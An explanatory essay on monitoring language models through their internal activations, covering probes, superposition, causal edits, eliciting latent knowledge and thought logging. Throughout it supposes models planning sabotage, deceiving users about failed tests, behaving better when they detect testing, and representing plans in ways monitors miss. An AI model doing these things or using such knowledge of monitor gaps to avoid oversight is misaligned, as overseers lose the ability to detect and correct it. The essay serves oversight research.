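# Monitoring every concept an AI model uses: what complete interpretability would add to watching behaviour

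## How concepts are represented inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text until it is good at predicting how a text continues. Training sets billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody writes its rules by hand. The finished model can translate, write software or operate other programs using methods it picked up during training. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, acknowledges that the company's researchers do not understand how models such as Claude do most of what they do.

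Interpretability research examines the numbers a model computes while it works. Much of this research assumes that the model represents concepts as patterns in those numbers. A concept can be a city, a bug in code or the situation of being tested, though researchers disagree about what counts as one concept. Complete interpretability would let an overseer see every concept the model represents, correctly labelled, while the model runs. No existing method does this, but the ideal is a useful standard for judging what overseers have now, which is mostly the model's output and a few partial views of its internal computation.

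### One token's path through the layers

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, produces one new token. Given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers it learned for that token during training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each of its vectors contains 4,096 numbers.

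Each layer does two things in turn. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector at "is" can pick up something from "Dallas". A feed-forward step then does further computation on the vector at that one token. Both steps add their result to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum:

h_new = h_old + attention(h_old) + feedforward(h_old + attention(h_old))

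After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, here " Austin", appends it to the text, and starts the next forward pass.

An activation is the vector that a layer holds at one token during a forward pass. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation produces 131,072 numbers per token, or about 131 million over a thousand-token answer. The residual stream is the running sum that each layer adds to. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel through which the parts of the network communicate across layers and positions, which makes it the natural place for a monitor to read. A monitor that reads only one layer can still miss what later layers add.

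### Watching the output and watching the computation

Behavioural monitoring means watching a model's output, which includes its answers, its tool calls (the commands it sends to other software) and its chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer or act. Chain of thought counts as behaviour, though it may look like a view of the inside, because the model writes it the same way it writes an answer. Each word comes out of a forward pass, and at each token the model reduces the 131,072 numbers to one choice from its vocabulary.

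The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides what can be monitored differently, into a model's chain of thought, its external actions, its messages to other AI systems and its internal activations. Separating written reasoning from actions is useful in practice because, in the experiments of *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only actions. Longer chains were typically easier to monitor, and current models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also recommends monitoring the chain of thought, but says this misses some misbehaviour.

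Internal monitoring means reading the activations while the model runs, so the overseer can learn of a concept that never reaches the text. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) reports that Anthropic claimed in July 2026 to have observed Claude noticing bugs in code in steps separate from its written chain of thought. Activations also exist before the software picks the next token, so a fast enough monitor could stop a tool call before the model finishes writing it. An activation is 4,096 unlabelled numbers rather than readable text, however, so an internal monitor is only as good as the method that turns those numbers into concepts.

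A developer can monitor both a model's internal activations and its behaviour. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI's October 2026 system screens much of its models' activity with classifiers on activations, then passes suspicious cases to an AI reviewer that reads the reasoning and tool use.

Auditors inspect a model before the developer releases it. They choose the inputs, can repeat a run as often as they like and may spend hours on a single activation. Their findings hold for the situations they thought to try, and a model that represents being tested may act differently in the audit than in use. Monitoring during a run covers the inputs the model actually receives, but it has to keep pace with the model and use little enough compute to be left on. A method that finds something in an audit has therefore worked under favourable conditions,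 and showing that it also works as a live monitor requires separate evidence.

### Features and probes

One number in an activation can correspond to several concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron (a unit whose output is one number) in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Someone watching only that number could not tell which of these the model was processing.

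Researchers therefore look for concepts in combinations of numbers. A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction, that they take to stand for one concept. A direction fixes proportions: so much of the first number, so much of the second, and so on through the list. If concepts correspond to directions, an activation is a weighted sum:

h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + ...

Here h is the activation, each d is the direction of one feature, scaled to length 1, and each x is the strength of that feature at this token, which is zero if the feature is absent. An old finding about word vectors makes the idea plausible. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction of their own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) also argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that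 the next layer can pick out a concept stored as a direction in a single step, while other storage formats would take several.

The general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis, although *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

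A probe is a small classifier that looks for one chosen concept. Its usual form is

score = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and b is a constant. The dot stands for multiplying each weight by the matching number and adding up the products. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI of three neurons. Researchers have it process texts about cats, average the activations and get [0.8, 0, 0.35]. If they use that list as w and set b to zero, a new activation of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] scores about 0.67 and [0.1, 0.9, 0] scores 0.08, so a threshold of 0.4 separates them. In practice, researchers often collect activations from texts with and without the concept and fit the w and b that best separate the two groups.

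For a model with activations of 4,096 numbers, one probe at one layer requires 4,096 multiplications per token, a tiny fraction of the computation in the forward pass. This explains much of the appeal of probes for live monitoring. Taylor and colleagues (2026) write in *Loss of Oversight* that developers are starting to deploy linear probes for some production uses, while more advanced ways of reading a model's internals remain experimental. But a probe finds only what it was trained to find, and it can miss cases that its training examples left out. If a model has separate directions for cats as pets and cats as a metaphor, a probe trained on texts about pets may miss the metaphor.

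Other methods do not require anyone to choose the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models, one that describes an activation in words and one that rebuilds the activation from that description.

### When features overlap

An activation of 4,096 numbers can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. When features lie along such directions, changing one doesn't affect the readings of the others. More than 4,096 concepts may well be useful to a model, and it can store them if their directions overlap. Storing more features than the activation has dimensions is called superposition.

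A small example has five concepts in two dimensions. Their directions have length 1 and are spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane, like the spokes of a wheel. In order around the wheel, they represent being tested, the French language, a bug in code, money and winter. Each concept has a probe that uses the concept's direction as w, sets b to zero and raises an alarm when its reading is above 0.5. A concept active at strength 1 adds to each probe's reading the cosine of the angle between its direction and the probe's. This is 1 for the probe's own concept, 0.31 for a concept 72 degrees away and −0.81 for one 144 degrees away.

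| Concept | Angle | Reading when only "being tested" is active | Reading when "being tested" and "bug in code" are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being tested | 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| French | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Bug in code | 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Money | 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Winter | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The monitor works when only one concept is active. When "being tested" and "bug in code" are active together, each lowers the other's reading to 0.19 (1 − 0.81), and together they raise the reading for French, whose direction lies between theirs, to 0.62 (0.31 + 0.31). The monitor therefore reports French, which is absent, and misses the two concepts that are present.

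A more sophisticated monitor would do no better on this activation, because the two active directions add up to an arrow of length 0.62 that points exactly along the French direction. The activation therefore contains the same two numbers as it would if French alone were present at strength 0.62. A method that chooses the explanation with the fewest active concepts would wrongly choose French. Of the ten possible pairs, five produce this kind of error; the other five are neighbours on the wheel and give correct readings.

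The arrangement is tolerable if concepts are rarely active at the same token. If each of the five is active at one token in ten, independently of the others, two or more are active together at about 8 percent of tokens. If each is active at one token in a hundred, this happens at about one token in a thousand. Many concepts are active at few tokens; for example, Elhage and colleagues note that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King.

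Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained tiny networks to compress five numbers, each representing a feature, into two and then recover the original five. They varied how often each feature was absent, meaning its number was zero. When all five features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon, the same shape as the wheel above.

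The networks gained from storing more features than they had dimensions only when the features were rare and a last step set negative values to zero. Without that step, interference always outweighed the benefit of the extra features. Combined with a negative constant, the step also removes small false readings. In the table's single-concept case, a constant of −0.31 brings the two neighbours down to zero and leaves the active concept at 0.69.

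These were toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real ones. Real activations have many more dimensions, which leaves room for directions to overlap less. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016 (one divided by the square root of 4,096), compared with 0.31 or 0.81 in the plane. But small overlaps add up. If a hundred other concepts are active at the same strength, together they typically shift one reading by about 0.16. A thousand shift it by about 0.5, the alarm threshold in the example. This arithmetic assumes random directions, and a trained model's directions may not be random.

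Overlap probably affects some concepts more than others. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), features that are frequent or important for the model's training task tend to get cleaner directions, while rare or unimportant ones can be packed together with less harm to performance on that task. An intention to sabotage could well come up rarely and contribute little to predicting text, so it may be among the harder concepts to read cleanly, however much it matters to an overseer.

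### Represented and used

Even if a monitor reads a concept correctly, the concept may not have affected what the model did. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes this as a fundamental problem of probing, because a probe finds a correlation between activations and a concept, which doesn't show whether later layers use the concept. Detecting a concept also does not reveal what the model is using it for. A model that sorts email has to represent fraud to recognise a fraudulent message, so a probe for fraud can correctly raise an alarm there, but the overseer would be wrong to conclude that the model is planning a fraud.

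The test for use is to change the representation and see whether the output changes. The Dallas prompt is the standard example. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude represents "Texas" on the way from "Dallas" to "Austin", though the word appears neither in the prompt nor in the answer. They then replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, and the model answered "Sacramento", as VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* describes. In the notation of directions, an edit of this kind takes the form

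h_edited = h − x_Texas · d_Texas + x_California · d_California

after which the remaining layers run as usual on the edited activation. If "Texas" had been an idle by-product, the answer would have stayed "Austin". Instead it changed to what the new state would require, and this is much better evidence than some arbitrary disturbance of the output would have been.

A list of active features does not show which of them affected the answer. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) labels features in a diagram of how a model processes the same prompt. Besides features for Texas and Dallas, the diagram includes one for "capital" in the financial sense and one that promotes the word "governor". A reader can guess that these last two contributed little to the answer "Austin", but only an intervention would show whether that is right.

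This test has limits. Where features overlap, editing one shifts the readings of others. On the wheel of five, adding French at full strength raises the readings for "being tested" and "bug in code" by 0.31 each, so a changed output may be partly due to those features. An unchanged output is even weaker evidence, since the model may hold the same information in a second direction or at another token. Use also depends on the task. Anthropic reported in 2026 that once Claude represents "France", it can use that representation to recall the country's capital, currency or continent, so an edit that leaves one answer unchanged may change another. Testing each concept also requires rerunning at least part of the forward pass with an altered activation. A live monitor that only reads activations can report what the model represents, but evidence that the model uses it has to come from experiments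 like these.

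## What a complete record of concepts would tell an overseer

Complete monitoring is an ideal in which an overseer receives a list of the concepts the model represents at each token, along with how strongly it represents each one. The list has to include every concept the model represents at that token and no others, and it has to arrive during the run.

A wrong label usually violates both conditions. If the reading method labels the pattern for "sabotage" as "winter", the list wrongly includes "winter" and omits "sabotage".

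### Showing that a concept is absent

One correct entry is enough to show that a model represented "being tested" during a run, even if the rest of the list is blank, but a correct entry can be hard to get. In *Interpretability Dreams*, the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah (2023) gives the example of an image-recognition network with a detector for dogs' heads. The layers just before it contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very accurately. A probe trained on one of those layers will therefore find a "dog detector", although the layer may represent only the parts.

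Showing that a concept was absent takes a longer argument:

1. If the model plans sabotage during a run, it represents sabotage at some token of that run.
2. The record contains every concept the model represents at every token.
3. Sabotage appears nowhere in the record.
4. Therefore the model did not plan sabotage during that run.

The argument fails without Premise 2, the first condition of complete monitoring. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team that studies models' internal mechanisms, asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?"

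Premise 1 is less secure than it looks. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a system can be sycophantic when the concept of sycophancy is not active in it, or even when it lacks that concept. Sycophancy may be a habit of the model rather than something it represents. Sabotage fits the premise better, because a plan to sabotage something has to specify an outcome. But the model might represent that outcome only as "delete the backups", and an overseer who searched a complete record for "sabotage" alone would then wrongly clear the model.

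Even an incomplete record gives some evidence that a concept is absent. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a run involves sabotage, and the reading method detects that concept nine times in ten when it is present and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the estimate should fall to about 1.1 percent (0.01 divided by 0.91). If the method detects this concept only two times in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 8.2 percent (0.08 divided by 0.98). Both rates are possible for a method that detects 90 percent of concepts overall, since rare concepts may be harder to read than common ones.

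Rob Wiblin argues in the introduction to his July 2025 interview with Nanda that picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should help, as long as other techniques fill the gaps. If a method misses a concept at one token in ten, at random, it will almost certainly detect a plan that stays active for 20 tokens. If the method has no entry for the concept, it will miss every occurrence, though an overseer might still notice the plan through other concepts it involves. Partial coverage is therefore a sensible goal for catching bad plans, but finding none is weak evidence that the model has none. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes his team's later shift in this more modest direction, from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that the team can test on today's models.

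Even with a complete record, the conclusion in line 4 covers only one run, because a different input might activate different features. To conclude that a model never plans sabotage, researchers would need a list of every feature the model can represent and an account of how those features interact. Elhage and colleagues write that enumerating all features would provide a "universal quantifier" over the basic units of the network's computation. Researchers could then go through the model's circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out some computation, and perhaps establish that circuits of a certain type do not exist. Elhage and colleagues see superposition as the main obstacle, because it prevents researchers from listing the features by going through the neurons one by one.

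Elhage and colleagues add that it would be more useful to show that features for deceptive behaviour play no part in certain circuits than to show that a model has no such features. A model that represents the world will represent bad behaviour too. A developer might try to show, for instance, that these features contribute to recognising scams but not to choosing what to tell the user. Olah hopes for claims as strong as "a model will never lie", but calls the route to them through a complete set of features vague and highly speculative.

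### What clean tests leave open

Without a view of the inside, the usual evidence that a model won't do something is that it has not done it in tests. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and testers draw n inputs independently from the same source that users will draw from. The chance that they see no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for use with more than 30 cases. Surgeons might otherwise assume that a complication they had never seen carried no risk.

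After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03 percent, which allows 3,000 failures over 10 million uses. The tests cannot show whether the true number is 3,000 or zero. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in 10 million uses would take 30 million clean tests.

The bound also assumes that use resembles the tests, and there are at least two reasons to doubt this. First, some users deliberately search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that there are a huge number of possible ways to do this and that developers can discover them only by trial. Second, if a model represents that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, even a million tests without a failure would put no limit on its failure rate in use.

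With complete monitoring, the overseer would need to extrapolate less, because the record would cover each of the 10 million runs as it happened. Behavioural monitoring can also cover every run, but a harmful run and a harmless one can produce the same output.

### Two reporters that give the same answers

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described a thought experiment about such a case. An AI operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to human judges, or to a model trained to imitate them. Many of these sequences are too complicated for the judges to follow, so they rely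 on the predicted video.

A sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera would produce a good video. Extra cameras would help, but a sophisticated enough plan could fool them too. But the predictor can predict what a tampered camera will show only if its computation somehow reflects the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting a model to report such information "eliciting latent knowledge".

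The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions about the vault. Developers would train it on cases where people know the right answer and hope that it stays accurate on harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

The direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of events into human terms. The predictor might represent what is at each point in space, for example, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The direct translator would search the points for the diamond and report the category that matches its location. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the predicted video and the actions, and reports that. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from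 the organisation where the three developed the problem, sets out the answers to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?":

| What the video shows | What has happened | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond on the pedestal | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond on the pedestal | Diamond gone | No | Yes |

In the training cases, people can tell what has happened, so the two reporters give the same answers, and the developers can't tell from those answers which one they have. If the human answers contain mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces them. The Alignment Research Center considered rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since the direct translator distinguishes situations that look alike on camera. But a reporter could earn this reward by randomising its answers.

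A complete record of the reporter's own computation would distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator during training, while their answers still agreed, because only the simulator would need to represent what a person would conclude from the video. This is an especially clear case of internal monitoring revealing a difference that behaviour on the available cases cannot.

The vault example also shows that the ideal of a complete record assumes correct labels. If researchers train a labelling method on cases that people can check, it may learn to name either what the model represents or what a person would expect the model to represent. Either way, the labels would be the same on every checkable case, just as the reporters' answers are. The ideal therefore assumes that someone has solved a problem of the same kind as the vault. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that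 work in the worst case. They don't say how likely training is to go wrong in this way, only that it isn't obvious which reporter it would produce.

### Concepts, beliefs and goals

Even if the overseer has a complete and correct record and "deception" appears in it, the overseer cannot tell from the entry alone whether the model is reading about deception, detecting it or planning it. The email sorter, for example, represents fraud in order to catch it.

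A complete record of concepts is much better at ruling out a plan to deceive than at confirming one. Suppose that 100 of a million runs involve such a plan, that every such plan uses the concept of deception, and that the concept also comes up innocently in 5 percent of the other runs. The record then rules out a plan in about 950,000 runs. The concept is active in the other 50,100 or so, but only about one in 500 of those involves a plan.

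Chalmers argues that a record of active concepts leaves out the propositions they form, which can be true or false, and the system's attitudes to those propositions. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". It may believe that members of some group are often refused loans, or it may have that as a goal. It may also assign the proposition a probability, or suppose it for the sake of argument. Chalmers therefore proposes thought logging, which would record a system's attitudes to propositions over time. In his simple example, a chess program's log has entries for the goal of winning, the judgement (held with 80 percent confidence) that a certain queen move will win, the resulting goal of making that move, and the move itself.

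A record of concepts might contain "deception" in all four of the following cases, whereas a thought log would tell them apart.

| What the model is doing | Possible entry in a thought log |
|---|---|
| Summarising a novel | Belief: the narrator deceived his brother about the will |
| Screening messages | Belief, 70 percent confidence: this message is a scam |
| Misleading a user | Goal: the user does not find out that the tests failed |
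| Answering honestly | Goal: I do not deceive the user about the failed tests |

In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from those facts. Nobody has that much information about a person, but Chalmers notes that researchers can have nearly that much about an AI system, since they can inspect its computation and rerun it under other conditions. They lack a theory of which computational facts amount to a belief or a goal. He expects the work to take decades.

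A full thought log may be impossible even in principle, because a system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. If it believes that it is raining, for example, it arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing. Chalmers suggests limiting the log to attitudes that are active at the time, or to the most significant ones. In a neural network, active attitudes would be in the activations and inactive ones in the weights, the fixed numbers set by training. An overseer reading a log of active attitudes would not see a goal that becomes active only in some rare situation until that situation arose.

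Existing methods can recover somewhat more than single concepts. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. Using probes, they could tell from its activations whether a given square held a black piece. When they edited the activations to change a piece's colour, the network chose moves that suited the edited board, which suggests that it used this information as its representation of the game. Feng and colleagues built probes that find names and countries in a model's activations and then match each name to its country, recovering statements such as "Greg lives in Italy".

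Both methods recover something like beliefs about small, artificial worlds, where researchers know the facts and can train a probe on them. Goals are harder, because researchers would have to know a model's goals by some other means before they could train a probe to recognise them. Sparse autoencoders don't need labelled examples, and Chalmers thinks that running one alongside a model could produce a log of the concepts it uses. He rules out a separate feature for every proposition, so researchers would need another method to work out how the concepts combine into propositions.

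A language model's thought log may also be hard to interpret. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), whether a false statement is strategic deception or a reflex depends on what the model believes, and those beliefs change easily with context. Models also readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An overseer who read "Goal: hide the error" in a log would still need to know whether the model was pursuing that goal or voicing a character who had it.

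Looking at how a representation affects later computation may help to settle such cases. In one approach that Chalmers discusses, a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring it about if the system's beliefs were true. On that view, "the tests failed and the user does not know" is a goal if it leads the model to choose words and actions that would keep the user ignorant, and a belief if the model uses it as information in pursuing some other goal. This fits well with the proposal to examine which circuits a deception feature takes part in.

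### Which gains need a complete record

An overseer could gain several things from seeing a model's concepts, and for most of them a partial record already provides something.

| Gain | What one correct entry could provide | What would require a complete record |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before an act | A reason to stop a tool call | Grounds for treating a lack of warnings as safety |
| Motive | A possible reason for the act | Grounds for ruling out other reasons |
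| Unspoken knowledge | A relevant fact that the model left out of its answer | Grounds for saying that it left out nothing else |
| Unforeseen concepts | A surprise worth investigating | Grounds for saying that no others remain |

The earlier the concept becomes active, the more warning the overseer gets. If a plan to delete files is active at token 50 and the model finishes writing the command at token 400, the overseer has 350 forward passes to react. If the concept first becomes active in the forward pass that completes the command, the overseer has almost no time to react, however good the record is.

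Of the things a complete record of concepts would help an overseer learn, motive is the one it would help with least, because a model can represent a concept without having it as a goal. If a model deletes a file while representing both "free up disk space" and "remove the evidence", the record shows both concepts but not which one led to the deletion. The overseer would still need to find that out, for example by editing out each concept in turn and rerunning the model.

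How much a complete record would reveal about unspoken knowledge depends on whether the overseer is asking about one run or the whole model. In the vault example, the overseer wants to know whether the camera is showing the truth on one occasion, so a single entry for tampering would be enough. Amodei hopes for more, suggesting that looking inside models might let developers describe what dangerous knowledge they have and systematically block every way of tricking them into revealing it. Both goals require knowledge of the whole model, so even a perfect record of the runs so far would not be enough.

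Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish methods that search a network for each concept on a human list from methods that take the network apart and then work out what each part does. Finding unforeseen concepts requires the second kind, which they favour because models often solve problems in unfamiliar ways. For example, one small network learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. A person would add the numbers and carry, but the network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, and nobody would have trained a probe for it beforehand.

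Someone also has to notice the unfamiliar entry. At a hundred concepts per token, a thousand-token answer produces 100,000 entries, far too many for a person to read every time. Chalmers suggests a search that retrieves the entries meeting some criterion, but a search for sabotage will miss strange concepts that the overseer didn't think to look for. Finding those would probably require a second AI system to read the record, and the overseer would then have to trust that system to judge which entries are surprising.

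A complete record of concepts would help a developer compare training methods, though seeing a bad plan does not show how to build a system without one. A developer who finds that a model intends to sabotage the developer's work can switch it off, but the next model may come out of training with the same intention. With the record, the developer could train several models in different ways and compare how often the plan appears. Watching behaviour would not allow that comparison if all the models behaved well.

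*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes an idea from *Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which Olah co-wrote. Developers with access to a model's internals could give feedback during training on both the output and how the model reached it. They could penalise a plan as well as the act it led to. But this training rewards any change that makes the plan disappear from the record. The model may stop forming the plan, or it may come to represent the plan in a way that the reading method misses. A complete record would rule out the second outcome, but a developer with a partial record could not tell from it which had happened, because the plan would be missing in both cases.

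## Whether "every concept" is a definable list

A complete record needs a rule for what counts as one concept. Otherwise, two overseers could draw up different lists from the same activations, and neither could show that the other had left something out. Researchers use "concept" to mean at least four things: a direction in the activations, an entry in a learned dictionary, a variable in the model's causal workings, and a category that people already use. All four may refer to the same thing for "Texas" in the Dallas prompt, but they do not for many other concepts.

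### Four candidates for a concept

If a concept is a direction, the list contains everything that a linear probe can read. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes looser and stricter versions of this idea. In the loosest, some probe scores every text with the concept higher than every text without it, however small the gap. The paper's own version requires the score to be close to 1 whenever the concept is present and close to 0 whenever it is absent. The next layer can compute whether two concepts are both present if they meet this stricter standard, but there may be no possible layer that could do so if they meet only the loosest one, so a probe that never makes a mistake may have found something the model could hardly use.

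Even the stricter version includes too much. Hänni and colleagues proved that the combination of any two input features can be read from a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights, as long as few features are active at once. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs. One of them might be "French and winter", which training has given no purpose, but an overseer who lists directions would still have to include it.

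Directions also depend on the coordinates a model uses. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) proved that if two models give identical scores to every possible next token, then under standard conditions their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear transformation and a shift. Such a transformation can leave the direction (1, 0) unchanged and move (0, 1) to (1, 1). Two features that did not overlap in one model then overlap by 0.71 in the other, although the outputs are the same. With new weights, a linear probe can still give the same scores after the change, but linear probes can miss properties that more complex probes find. On a task about agreement between tokens, Lee and Kondor's quadratic probes, which multiply readings together, scored 16.8 to 20.0 points higher than linear probes on a measure of how well a probe ranks positive cases above negative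 ones.

A learned dictionary gives a finite list, but researchers choose its length, and two dictionaries for the same model can differ. The entries also may not match the labels people give them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how relevant a concept, such as brain science, was to each of 160,000 snippets of text. The researchers then checked whether the matching feature was active on the relevant snippets. The features did not fit their labels perfectly, and there was some evidence that several features together represented one broad topic.

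Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, define a feature as a node in a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities in a computation depend on which others. Such a feature has an input side, which determines its value for each text, and an output side, which determines how that value affects the result. "French and winter" is not on the list if nothing later in the model uses it. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) treats the goal of a sparse autoencoder as finding a causal model of the network, so an ideal dictionary would list the variables in that causal model. This definition is probably the closest of the four to what an overseer needs. The list would still omit some things worth knowing, such as a model's recognition that it is being tested, when this doesn't affect the output.

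Human categories are the easiest to read, and they can be defined without a model. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), for example, treats a feature's value as depending only on the input text. But people can always coin new categories, so nobody could finish a list of "every human category". The list would also omit any method that people did not think of, such as the waves that a small network used for modular addition.

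### How many concepts fit in an activation

One might hope that the size of an activation limits the length of the list. The limit depends on how much overlap between directions the model can tolerate. Suppose someone draws N random directions in d dimensions. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−dε²/2), and there are about N²/2 pairs. The expected number of pairs that overlap too much is therefore at most

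N² × exp(−dε²/2)

This is below 1 as long as N is smaller than exp(dε²/4). The expected number of such pairs is then below 1, so at least one draw must contain none, and N directions can fit. For d = 4,096, the formula gives about 28,000 directions if the tolerated overlap ε is 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ if it is 0.2. A careful arrangement may fit more than a random one.

*Representational Capacity* (2026) likewise describes the number of concepts a model can represent as growing exponentially with its dimension. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* distinguishes storing features from reading them with linear probes, and finds that exponentially many features can be stored and exponentially many can be read. Geometry therefore sets no useful limit on how many concepts an overseer might have to list.

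A model also has to compute with its features, which is harder than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derived a much lower limit on the number of features for a broad class of tasks. One such task is rearranging m features into any order that the parameters specify. There are m! orders, and B bits of parameters can distinguish at most 2^B of them, so B must be at least log₂(m!), which grows like m log m. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² parameters. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, m log m cannot exceed a constant multiple of n², so n neurons can compute with at most about n²/log n features.

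With n = 4,096 and the constant set to 1, the bound is about 2 million. The true constant could change this figure considerably, but the gap between millions and 10¹⁷ is too wide for that to matter much. Adler and Shavit extended the bound to networks that sometimes make mistakes and constructed networks that come close to it.

In Hänni and colleagues' own construction, each neuron adds up a random subset of features and activates when at least two of them are present. The network detects whether two particular features are both present by averaging the neurons connected to both, which dilutes interference from other features. With added error-correcting layers, a network of width d can imitate a circuit with about d^1.5 features at each step. For d = 4,096, that is about 262,000 features, leaving out logarithmic factors that may be large.

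The same kind of network can compute all pairs of m features with only about m^(2/3) neurons. This is consistent with Adler and Shavit's limit, which comes from the need to record which of many possible tasks the network performs, because a network that computes every pair has no such choice to record.

How many features are active at once also matters, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, worked out for a layer that must say, for every pair of features, whether both are present. They assume random directions and random inputs with k of m features active. To get every answer right with high probability, a layer with the best common threshold needs an activation of about

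k × (3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²

dimensions. The formula is exact only in the limit of many features, but it gives an idea of the proportions:

| Features stored | Active at once | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | about 1,370 |
| 1 billion | 10 | about 1,660 |
| 1 million | 100 | about 20,600 |

A model needs about a fifth more dimensions to store a thousand times as many features, but fifteen times more dimensions to have ten times as many active at once. It could therefore have an enormous number of concepts, while an overseer would see only a short list at any one token. The practical difficulty would be knowing all the possible concepts well enough to recognise whichever few appear.

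### Concepts that are not single directions

The counts so far assume that each concept has one direction. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another. Editing the position on the circle could change the model's answer to questions such as which day falls two days after Monday.

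If a model represents the days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. A probe that points at Tuesday reads 1 on Tuesday, 0.62 on Monday and Wednesday, and −0.22 on Sunday and Thursday. Moving two days ahead means turning by about 103 degrees, whatever the starting day. A record with seven separate entries would give the right day but leave out this circular structure, which explains why the model can count days.

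Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* argues that circles of this kind are compatible with linear representation, which on its reading requires only that features add together and that a stronger feature is a longer arrow in the same direction. A two-dimensional feature can meet both conditions. Each point on the circle then defines its own direction, so there are infinitely many directions. If the model represented midnight on Tuesday as lying between Tuesday and Wednesday, that continuity would be one sign that the directions belong to a single feature. An overseer could then list one concept, "day of the week", and give its position as an angle.

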